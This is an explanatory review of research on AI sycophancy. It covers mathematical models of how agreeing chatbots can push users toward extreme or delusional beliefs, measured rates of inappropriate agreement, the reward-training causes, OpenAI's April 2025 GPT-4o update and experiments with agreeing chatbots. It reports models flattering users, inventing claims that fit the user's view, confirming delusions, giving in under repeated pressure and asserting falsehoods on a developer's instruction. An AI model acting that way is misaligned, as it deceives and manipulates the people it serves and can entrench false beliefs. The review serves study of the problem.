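Dean and Morgenstern's model, which represents preferences as a direction, gives the same answer as averaging, which is that an exact mirror changes nothing.

The model resets the user's arrow to length 1 after each update, so it can represent what someone believes but not how strongly they believe it. Without the reset, every agreeing reply would make the arrow longer, as in the recommender models where interest can grow without limit. The two versions differ only in whether strength can change, but whether agreement entrenches a belief is mostly a question of whether it strengthens that belief.

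The model does predict that an assistant can shift a user's view by elaborating on it. Suppose a reply points ten degrees away from the user's current view, which is close enough to feel like agreement, since the cosine is 0.98. With a step size, η, of 0.1, the reply turns the user's view by about 0.9 degrees. If every later reply also stays ten degrees ahead, the view will have turned 90 degrees after about 100 replies, without the user hearing anything that sounded like disagreement.

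### Users who favor what they already believe

In a well-known experiment from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people with opposing views the same mixed evidence, and both sides became more extreme. Each side had accepted the evidence it liked and picked holes in the rest. Dandekar and colleagues add this biased assimilation to the averaging rule:

x′ = (wx + xᵇs) / (w + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s))

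The parameter b is the strength of the bias. A person at x multiplies the support they hear for the position by xᵇ, and the support they hear for its opposite by (1 − x)ᵇ. At x = 0.60 and b = 1, the two multipliers are 0.6 and 0.4. At b = 2 they are 0.36 and 0.16, so support for the position counts more than twice as much as support for its opposite. At b = 0 both multipliers are 1, and the rule is ordinary averaging.

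Dandekar and colleagues first apply the rule to one person and a source that never changes, such as a newspaper. If b is greater than 1, where readers end up depends on where they start. Those above a threshold move all the way to 1, and those below it move all the way to 0. For b = 2 the threshold is 1 − s, which is 0.4 for a newspaper at s = 0.6. If b is less than 1, every reader ends up at the same point, which is 0.69 for the same newspaper when b = 0.5. If b is exactly 1, readers move to whichever end the newspaper leans toward, or stay where they are if it is perfectly balanced.

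An assistant that mirrors its user is not a fixed source, because it moves when the user does. Dandekar and colleagues do not analyze this case, so what follows is an extension of their model and not one of their theorems. Replacing s with x gives

x′ = (wx + xᵇ⁺¹) / (w + xᵇ⁺¹ + (1 − x)ᵇ⁺¹)

The user moves up if x′ is greater than x. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by the denominator and canceling wx leaves

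xᵇ⁺¹(1 − x) > x(1 − x)ᵇ⁺¹

Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) reduces this to xᵇ > (1 − x)ᵇ. For any b above 0, this is true exactly when x is above 0.5. Each reply therefore moves every user further in the direction they already lean. Beliefs stay fixed only at 0, 0.5 and 1, so these users keep moving toward 0 or 1. If b = 0, the two sides are equal and nobody moves, as under averaging.

A source that mirrors the user therefore pushes their belief to an extreme if they are even slightly biased, while a fixed source does so only when b is above 1. The user with b = 0.5 would settle at 0.69 with a newspaper at 0.6, but goes all the way to 1 with a mirror.

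The table shows a user with w = 1 and b = 1 who starts at 0.60.

| Replies so far | Assistant that mirrors the user | Source that stays at 0.60 | Balanced source at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The mirror and the source at 0.60 have the same effect at first because they start by expressing the same view. The gap of 0.08 or 0.09 after five replies comes from the feedback loop, since only the mirror's replies get stronger as the user's belief does. After ten replies, the mirror has raised the user's belief to 0.99.

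How fast this happens depends on b. The user in the table goes from 0.60 to 0.63 after one reply, but a user with b = 0.1 needs about six. Such a small bias could easily have no visible effect in a short conversation.

Dandekar and colleagues also study two groups of people who start equally far from neutral on opposite sides, and who are h times as likely to have ties within their own group as with the other. If the bias b is at least 1, the groups move to opposite extremes. If b is below 2/(h + 1), they meet in the middle. For values in between, they settle into lasting disagreement. For example, with b = 0.5, groups with h = 2 reach consensus, groups with h = 4 settle at 0.87 and 0.13, and groups with h = 9 settle at 0.98 and 0.02. Someone who discusses a subject only with a mirroring assistant is like a group with no outside ties, so any bias is enough to move them to an extreme.

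### Evidence made to fit a guess

The users in these models have opinions but do not reason about evidence. Batista and Griffiths consider a user who reasons perfectly, except for not knowing that the chatbot's examples are slanted. The user has several hypotheses about some pattern in the world and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h). They tell the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*, picking each with the probability they give it. The chatbot then supplies a piece of evidence, d, of the sort that would be typical if h\* were true. The user takes d for a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule:

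new p(h) = p(d|h)p(h) / Σp(d|h′)p(h′)

Here p(d|h) is the chance of seeing d if h is true, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses.

Batista and Griffiths prove in three lines that one exchange leaves the user's belief unchanged on average. The first line gives the average new belief, weighting the belief for each combination of h\* and d by the probability of that combination, p(d|h\*)p(h\*). The new belief depends on the evidence d but not on h\*, the hypothesis that prompted it, so in the second line they move it outside the sum over h\*. This leaves Σp(d|h\*)p(h\*), the total probability that the chatbot supplies d. In the third line, this total cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the same sum, leaving p(d|h)p(h) added up over every possible piece of evidence. For any given h, the probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1, so the average new belief is p(h), the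 same as before.

Suppose a user is 60% sure of hypothesis A over hypothesis B, and evidence favors the true hypothesis 60% of the time. The user names A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the chatbot generates evidence as if the named hypothesis were true. It therefore supplies evidence for A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. That evidence raises the user's confidence in A to 69%, while evidence for B lowers it to 50%. The user's average confidence afterward is 0.52 × 69% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, the same as at the start.

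Individual users' beliefs do change. In the example, nobody is still at 60% after the exchange. After many more exchanges, 60 out of 100 such users become almost certain of A and the other 40 almost certain of B. These proportions are the same whether A or B is true, because the conversation adds no information about the world. If B is true, an honest chatbot would eventually convince all 100 users of it.

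Even when the average across all users stays the same, a study that grouped them by the leaning they stated would find the two sides moving apart. Among users who start at 60%, those who name A to the chatbot end up at 61.5% on average after one exchange, and those who name B end up at 57.7%. Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction about certainty in an experiment with a number puzzle.

### A hundred rounds with a sycophant

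Chandra and colleagues give the chatbot a dial for sycophancy. Their user considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. In the simulations the true answer is "safe". Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability they currently give it.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each fact favors the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5.
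3. The chatbot replies. With probability π, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, in the belief that the chatbot always reports a random fact.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

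A user who is 50% confident in the false answer gives it odds of 1 to 1. If the user trusts the chatbot, each reply that supports the false answer multiplies those odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and each reply that supports the true one divides them by 1.5. To reach 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, the user needs to hear 12 more replies for the false answer than against it. Eleven more would give odds of about 86 to 1, and 12 more give about 130 to 1.

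This hardly ever happened with an honest chatbot. Spirals were already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and their rate rose with π, reaching one half at π = 1. A completely sycophantic chatbot gives its users no information about the world, so about half of them become convinced of the truth and the other half of the falsehood.

In the model, a user who assigns probability p to the false answer hears support for it with probability πp + 0.4(1 − π). A spiral begins to sustain itself when this exceeds half, which happens when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. At π = 0.5 the threshold is 60%, which an undecided user passes after hearing two more replies for the false answer than against it. At π = 0.2 the threshold is 90%. If π is below one-sixth, the replies favor the truth on balance however strongly the user believes the false answer, so a spiral requires an unlucky run of misleading facts. In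 conversations of unlimited length, the chance of a spiral is about 0.8% at π = 0, 31% at π = 0.5, and 50% at π = 1.

Chandra and colleagues cite tests of leading models as a rough indication that π is between 50% and 70%. Those tests counted how often models gave way to users on medical and mathematical questions with correct answers. A model that gives way when a user disputes a sum might not choose its evidence to suit the user in an open-ended conversation, so the figure is a loose guide to π.

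A fully sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model (π = 1) is also more dangerous than the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' model. The fully sycophantic chatbot confirms what the user has just said in every reply. Batista and Griffiths' chatbot sometimes supplies evidence against the user's guess, because some evidence would count against the guess even if it were true. Of 100 users who start out 60% sure of a false answer, about 74 eventually become convinced of it in Chandra and colleagues' model, compared with 60 in Batista and Griffiths' model.

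To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of false claims, Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that made random claims with probability π, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every π above 0. An invented claim does more harm when it agrees with the user's opinion, because the user is then more likely to repeat that opinion and receive another claim that supports it.

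### True facts and suspicious users

Preventing the chatbot from inventing claims reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. When this chatbot is being sycophantic, it checks its two facts for one that supports the user. If the user has stated the false opinion, at least one fact supports it 64% of the time. If the user has stated the true opinion, the reply supports the false one only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. At π = 1, the replies therefore support the false opinion more than half the time once the user is about 71% sure of it. In an unlimited conversation, the chance of a spiral is about 15%, compared with 50% when the chatbot can invent claims and 0.8% when it picks its facts at random. In the 100-round simulations, even a factual chatbot with π = 0.1 caused significantly more spirals than an honest one.

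Chandra and colleagues also modeled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises their beliefs about π and the question together. If the chatbot keeps endorsing whatever they say, they learn to discount its endorsements. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From π = 0.6 upward they became less common again, because sycophancy that frequent is easy to detect.

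Suspicious users did worse when the chatbot could use only true facts. In that case, the rate of spirals rose with π and was significantly above the honest baseline at π = 0.2 and higher. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts to please the user is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. Users can notice when a chatbot contradicts itself to please them, but a run of true, one-sided facts might be chance.

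The suspicious user has a correct model of the chatbot's behavior except for the unknown value of π, so the odds in favor of a false answer may rise or fall but stay at their starting value on average, across all the values of π the user considered possible. Odds that start at 1 and average 1 can reach 99 in at most one conversation out of 99. This means at most about 1% of conversations with a suspicious user can end in a catastrophic spiral, averaged over π, although the rate may be higher at particular values. Chandra and colleagues point out that small rates matter when a chatbot has a billion users, but their headline figure of one half applies only to users who suspect nothing.

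In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users can discount the flattery they expect, so only flattery beyond that amount affects their choices.

### The echo trap

In the Bayesian models, confidence has no natural resting place short of certainty. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a force that pulls people back. They describe a user's belief by its log-odds, H, which is positive when the user leans toward the delusion, negative when they lean toward reality, and zero when they are undecided. In the symmetrical version of the model, H changes at the rate

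dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The term aH represents the assistant's push. Its strength, a, is the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery, so a is zero if either factor is zero. The term 2r sinh(H) represents the user's tendency to reconsider, which grows very quickly as H moves away from zero.

If a is less than 2r, the tendency to reconsider dominates and the user returns to being undecided. If a is greater than 2r, being undecided is unstable, and even the slightest lean grows until the user settles at one of two points, equally far from neutral on opposite sides. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. Users settle at about 84% confidence in the delusion or in reality when a = 1.5, and at about 90% when a = 2.

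This model can also represent entrenchment, because users who have settled on the delusion resist evidence. Ghosh and colleagues add a term for outside evidence that pushes H steadily toward reality. With r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the evidence changes the user's mind only if its push is stronger than about 0.33. At a = 2, the push must be stronger than about 0.90. The push needed nearly triples even though confidence rises by only six percentage points. Once the user's mind has changed, the user settles on the realistic side and stays there even if the evidence stops.

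Ghosh and colleagues chose all of these quantities for illustration and did not estimate them from people. The tipping point shows that a small increase in sycophancy could in principle have a large effect, but nobody has measured where real users are relative to it.

### Other people in the loop

The echo trap has one user and one assistant. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, criticizes earlier models, including their own, for leaving out other people. It simulates 1,000 people who each talk with an assistant and also drift toward their friends' views. Without intervention, they settle on the delusion together, because friends who are all talking with sycophantic assistants don't correct one another. If a few well-connected people learn the truth and stick to it, they can bring the whole network back to the truth. But the simulated people adopt the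 delusion twice as quickly as they abandon it, so they would lean toward it even without an assistant.

Assistants may also connect people who never meet, since developers train them on what many people write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds such an AI to DeGroot's averaging rule. The AI combines the population's current beliefs into a single output and feeds it back to everyone. Suppose half the population is at 0.4 and half at 0.6, the AI has learned only from the second half, and everyone gives its output a weight of one quarter. The first half moves to 0.45 and the second half stays put, so the average rises from 0.50 to 0.525 although nobody has learned anything. The two halves are closer together, but the average may have moved away from the truth.

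Qiu and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion with Bayesian users. They prove that a community will inevitably lock in a false belief if its members and the AI learn from one another and trust one another at least moderately. Both of these models predict that users' beliefs will converge. A study that finds such convergence among users of an assistant would therefore be evidence against a feedback loop confined to each person's conversations, but not against one shared across users.

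### What has to be true for a spiral

All the Bayesian spirals depend on users treating each reply as independent evidence. A user who gives the chatbot's replies half the usual weight, measured in log-odds, needs 23 net confirmations instead of 12 to reach 99% confidence. A user who realizes that the chatbot would have agreed with anything gives its agreement no weight, so their confidence doesn't change. People may fall anywhere in this range, and the same person might discount praise for a poem but accept a list of supporting facts.

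The Bayesian users also forget nothing. If a tenth of their accumulated log-odds faded between replies, even an unbroken run of confirmations would raise their confidence to only about 98%, just short of the threshold for a catastrophic spiral. If half faded, their confidence would never pass 69%. Mehta and colleagues estimated this kind of fading from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. The direct influence of a chatbot's delusional message on what the user wrote had a half-life of less than one user message. Users' own earlier delusional messages influenced them for longer, with a half-life of about 2.4 messages, so some of the chatbot's effect may have persisted through what it led users to write.

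Most of these models also omit outside sources. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a fact from an honest outside source supports the truth 60% of the time and the falsehood 40% of the time, so on average it cancels only a fifth of one confirmation. A nearly convinced user with a fully sycophantic chatbot would need more than five such facts per reply to start recovering. Stronger evidence, such as a test result that is 99 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true, would cancel more than 11 confirmations at once.

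Finally, the simulated users ask about the same question 100 times, and the hundredth agreement affects them as much as the first. Real users may get bored, change the subject or find constant agreement irritating, as viewers tire of recommendations that are too similar. In Chandra and colleagues' model, someone who starts out undecided and stops after five replies can't get past 88% confidence, even if every reply agrees with them. That is still a large change for a short conversation, and an experiment could detect it in a single session.

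## How far assistants agree with users, and whether agreement grows in a conversation

In the models, an assistant's effect on a user depends on how often it agrees when it shouldn't, and on whether its replies go further than the user's view. Researchers have measured the first many times, mostly by sending assistants scripted messages. On one 2026 test, rates ranged from under 1% to almost 48% across AI models. Far fewer studies have measured whether assistants go further than their users.

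### How researchers test for agreement

One way to measure agreement is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy, then repeated each question with the words "I strongly believe the answer is" and a wrong option. If a model picks that option more often the second time, the user's opinion is the likely reason. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni make a similar comparison in a test called PARROT, but state the false answer authoritatively. They also track the model's confidence in each option, which can show a shift toward the false answer even if the model's choice stays the same.

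Researchers can compare what a model tells people on opposite sides of a matter of opinion. The "mirroring" part of Syco-Bench, a test used in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), measures how much a model's position depends on the user's. If a model rated a four-day working week 7 out of 10 for a supporter and 4 for an opponent, the 3-point difference would be mirroring. The first evidence that models do this came from two 2023 studies, which *SPINE* (2026) summarizes as showing that models shift toward the beliefs users express.

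Another method is to challenge an answer the model has already given. If a model correctly says that 17 × 6 is 102 and the user replies, "Are you sure? I get 112," a sycophantic model apologizes and accepts 112. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged the answers of three models, now outdated, to questions on mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge 58% of the time, according to a summary by UNU, the United Nations University. But three-quarters of these changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and only 15% of all responses changed from right to wrong.

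*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) points out that switching to the user's answer can also be reasonable when a model is unsure. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is 55% sure of one and assumes the user is right 60% of the time. If the user disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 45%, so it should switch. A model that started at 95% would fall only to 93% and should keep its answer. A test that counts every switch as sycophancy would penalize both models equally for switching.

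For personal dilemmas, researchers often compare models with people. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Kelley and Riedl selected 250 posts in which the top comment blamed the writer, and turned each into a neutral description and a question about whether the writer was justified. A question might be whether someone was justified in skipping a friend's wedding to go to a concert. If a model answers yes, it agrees with the user and disagrees with the top comment.

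Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models were nearly 50% more sycophantic than people, even when users described unethical, illegal or harmful behavior. The size of this gap depends on which people the models are compared with, since strangers on a forum are probably blunter than friends.

Users are often right, so a high rate of agreement isn't necessarily a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only agreement with claims that needed correction or qualification. They compiled 3,298 messages and labeled the claim in each in advance, for example as false or contested. A language model then graded the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts matched the majority of human raters on 92% of a sample of 299 replies.

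### Rates in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found a similar spread on medical questions. In conversations of several turns, it found sycophancy in 0.4% of replies from GPT-OSS-120B and 14% of those from a version of DeepSeek-R1.

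The rate of agreement also depends on how the user sounds. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% of messages from users who did not. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise found that models agree more with users who seem more committed to their position. An assistant could therefore contribute to a feedback loop even if the model itself stays the same. If its agreement makes users more certain, they will write more firmly and get more agreement in return.

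This difference matters in Chandra and colleagues' model, where a spiral can sustain itself only if the assistant is sycophantic in more than one-sixth of its replies. An assistant at 14% is just below that limit, while one at 34% gives replies that favor the false belief once the user is about 69% sure of it. The measured rates are only a rough guide to the rate in the model, because the test messages were written to provoke agreement and the model assumes a user who trusts every reply.

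Developers describe their newest models as less sycophantic, but often without giving a rate. In the GPT-5 system card, a safety document published with the model, OpenAI listed "minimizing sycophancy" among its significant advances. An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, although the updated models still showed substantial levels of harmful behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

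Progress has not been uniform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt (an app developer's standing instructions to the model) instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. This is deference to the developer rather than the user, but a developer could use it to make an assistant more flattering.

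Rates can also change while a model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that an OpenAI model completely reversed its behavior when accessed through the same API two months later.

### Why training can reward agreement

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings. Raters choose the better of two replies to the same message. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to choose replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with users.

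Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three public collections of ratings to check whether raters prefer the more agreeable of two replies. In HH-RLHF, collected by Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The replies in the remaining pairs were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' replies, but only 52% in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

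Much of this preference was harmless, because raters also favored agreement when the user was right. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the results depended on who was rating. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable reply slightly more often, by 2.3 points. Training on human ratings can therefore lead a model to flatter users, but it doesn't always do so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed the ratings without training a model on them, so their results can't show how much sycophancy a 59% preference would produce.

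Developers also use AI judges in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with judges that rewarded either one of these qualities or its opposite. After 10 training steps, copies rewarded for a quality agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those rewarded for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.9% versus 36.9% on average).

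The gap was small even though the researchers had deliberately picked 20 qualities likely to produce it. When they picked 20 at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that training can amplify a bias in the grading instructions, but this alone wouldn't explain why some models agree 48% of the time and others almost never.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training for user approval is an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting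 sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results from users.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating problems with a model's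 behavior as grounds for delaying a release, even when users like the model.

A thumbs-up is like a click on a recommended video, since both record what a user liked at that moment. But OpenAI used the ratings to train one model for everyone. Qiu and colleagues expect training on pooled data to draw a whole population toward the same beliefs. In this case, though, the training made the model more likely to agree with whoever was using it, which could reinforce opposite beliefs in different people.

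### Repeated pressure

Models give in to users more often when users have more than one chance to persuade them. In *Why LLMs Give In*, sycophancy on medical questions rose from 2.53% of replies in single exchanges to 6.99% in longer ones, with increases in four of the five models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sycophancy rose by 12.8 percentage points across six models when they had to reconsider their answers repeatedly. Their accuracy fell by 6.3 points, so the models weren't simply correcting mistakes.

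Kelley and Riedl measured how the odds that a model has switched sides change over a debate. One copy of Qwen3 235B argued for a position on a debate topic, and another copy argued against it for ten rounds. The first copy could defend its position, concede points or reconsider. After every round, a third model judged whether the first copy had switched sides. The odds that it had switched rose by about 65% per round. At that rate, a debate with a 1% chance of a switch in the first round would have about a 48% chance by the tenth.

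When the simulated user wanted a shortcut that conflicted with a long-term goal, the odds that the model would endorse it also rose, by about 42% per round over ten rounds. The instructions in both experiments explicitly allowed the model to change its position, so some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to good arguments.

Jiang and colleagues had real people debate GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, with the chatbot instructed to oppose each participant's view on a topic such as whether high schools should require community service. The gap between the chatbot's position and the participant's fell from about 3.5 points on a five-point scale to 1.7. Participants hardly changed their opinions. The chatbot moved by an average of 1.2 points, which usually brought it closer to neutral but not over to the participant's side.

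Participants reported that the gap narrowed much less than the researchers measured, and on average they rated the chatbot's sycophancy slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the chatbot changed its stance less often as the conversation went on. Both this finding and Kelley and Riedl's can be true, because Kelley and Riedl counted how many models had switched sides by each round, while Jiang and colleagues counted new changes at each turn. If 10% of the models that still hold their original position switch in each round, and none switch back, new switches fall from 10% to 9% to 8.1% of the original group, while the total that have switched rises from 10% to 19% to 27.1%. In practice some models switch back, but Fanous and colleagues found that sycophantic behavior, once it appeared, persisted 78.5% of the time.

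### What the assistant knows about the user

A long conversation does not by itself make an assistant more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put different material before each test message and measured how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed. Some of the material was personal, meaning that it described or involved an invented user. The long conversations were written in advance and contained 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words.

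| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile raised the rate in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the user and the message. But a long personal conversation raised the rate even when it was with a different user. Real memory systems hold less complete and less relevant information than these profiles, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said memory sometimes made sycophancy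 worse, but it had no evidence of a general increase.

Kelley and Riedl found that the effect of personal details depends on the assistant's role. They gave each model a randomly chosen description of the user, and a judge compared the reply with one written without the description. If the description made no difference, the personalized reply would win half the comparisons.

Personalization can make an assistant sound more supportive while it disagrees more. When the user asked for advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The models used what they knew about the user to suggest that the real problem was something else. In the Reddit dilemmas, personal details made the replies warmer but did not change how much blame they assigned.

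In debates, the personalized reply was the more "open" one (it hedged more, asked more questions and sounded less certain) in 70% of comparisons. Giving the model the user's age, sex, education and income was enough to produce this effect, but giving it a paragraph about Washington, D.C., was not. Openness isn't always sycophancy, though, because when the user had just agreed with the model's argument, a more hesitant reply supported their shared position less strongly.

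Over ten rounds of debate, the odds that the model would switch sides were about 2.4 times as high with rebuttals based on the user's supposed personal experience as with ordinary rebuttals. A description of the user did not significantly increase the chance of a switch. In Jiang and colleagues' conversations, participants' personal stories preceded a change in the chatbot's stance about 40% of the time, but logical arguments were just as effective. Their personalized chatbot moved by 1.5 points and the standard one by 1.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

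### Matching the user or going further

In most of these experiments, the assistant starts out disagreeing with the user and then moves toward the user's view. This is sycophancy if the arguments don't justify the change, but it doesn't expose users to views more extreme than their own. At the end of the conversation, Jiang and colleagues' chatbot still supported the participant's position less, on average, than the participant did. According to the averaging rule, its replies should have slightly moderated participants' opinions throughout the conversation.

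An assistant that moves past the user's position would have the opposite effect. Suppose a user at 0.60, where 0.50 is neutral, gives equal weight to their own view and each reply. The first reply matches the user's view, the second is 5% further from neutral than the user's view at that point, the third is 10% further, and so on up to 45% for the tenth. After ten replies the user is at about 0.78, whereas they would have stayed at 0.60 if every reply had matched their view.

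Average scores can hide this kind of escalation. If one assistant scores 5 out of 9 for sycophancy on every turn, and another climbs steadily from 1 to 9, both average 5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found conversations with nearly the same overall score that developed very differently from turn to turn. It also measured escalation directly and found less in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o.

Going further would do the most harm with delusional users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested six models in simulated conversations with distressed users, some of whom were also delusional. When four open models validated a delusional user's feelings, they also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm in 73–81% of those replies. With users who were distressed but not delusional, the figure was 28–38%. For two proprietary models, it was below 5% in both cases, so a model can comfort someone without confirming their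 delusion. The paper argues that each failure to challenge a delusion makes it harder for the model to intervene later. That difficulty could keep an assistant agreeing for a long time, but it doesn't necessarily make each reply more extreme than the last.

### Ways of reducing agreement

One simple remedy is to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. "My colleagues are shutting me out" becomes "Are my colleagues shutting me out?" UK AISI found that this made models less sycophantic, and that a two-step version worked best. Messages phrased as questions from the start received the least sycophantic replies. The rewriting removes signs of how committed the user is, and those same signs would drive the feedback loop if users became more certain over time.

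Other methods change what happens inside the model. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that models often assumed users wanted emotional support or companionship, and that these assumptions were linked to sycophantic replies. It then used this link to reduce sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* tries to locate and correct the small part of a model's network responsible for sycophancy.

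Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants should sometimes ignore the user's profile, for example when a message calls for a factual correction. They also recommend checking the ratings used in training for cases where people preferred agreement with false claims. They did not test either proposal. Removing personal information could make models less likely to question the assumptions of people who ask for advice, since that information helped them do so in Kelley and Riedl's experiments.

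Training against sycophancy can make an assistant needlessly negative. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

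## Experiments with assistants told to agree

To test whether agreement changes people's views, researchers randomly assign them to chatbots that differ mainly in whether they are told to support the user, disagree, or stay neutral. Agreeing chatbots have made people more certain of their views and sometimes slightly more extreme. The largest effects come from comparisons with a chatbot that criticizes the user, so criticism accounts for part of the difference.

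### Political opinions after one conversation

The three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* had 3,285 participants altogether. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The researchers told one group's chatbot to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control, and another group's to question the participant's beliefs and introduce other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with ordinary GPT-4o, and a control group talked with the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were.

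Iyer found that, compared with the control group, people who talked with the agreeing chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeing chatbot made people 2.28 points less extreme. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts would move a supporter of gun control from 70 to about 73 with the agreeing chatbot, or to about 68 with the disagreeing one. If opponents moved equally far in the opposite direction, the agreeing chatbot would widen the gap between the two sides by about 5 points.

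Ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. It may still have had a small effect. The groups averaged about 270 people, and detecting an effect half as large as the agreeing chatbot's would take about four times as many. Still, the result means that the 2.68 points can't serve as an estimate of an ordinary assistant's effect.

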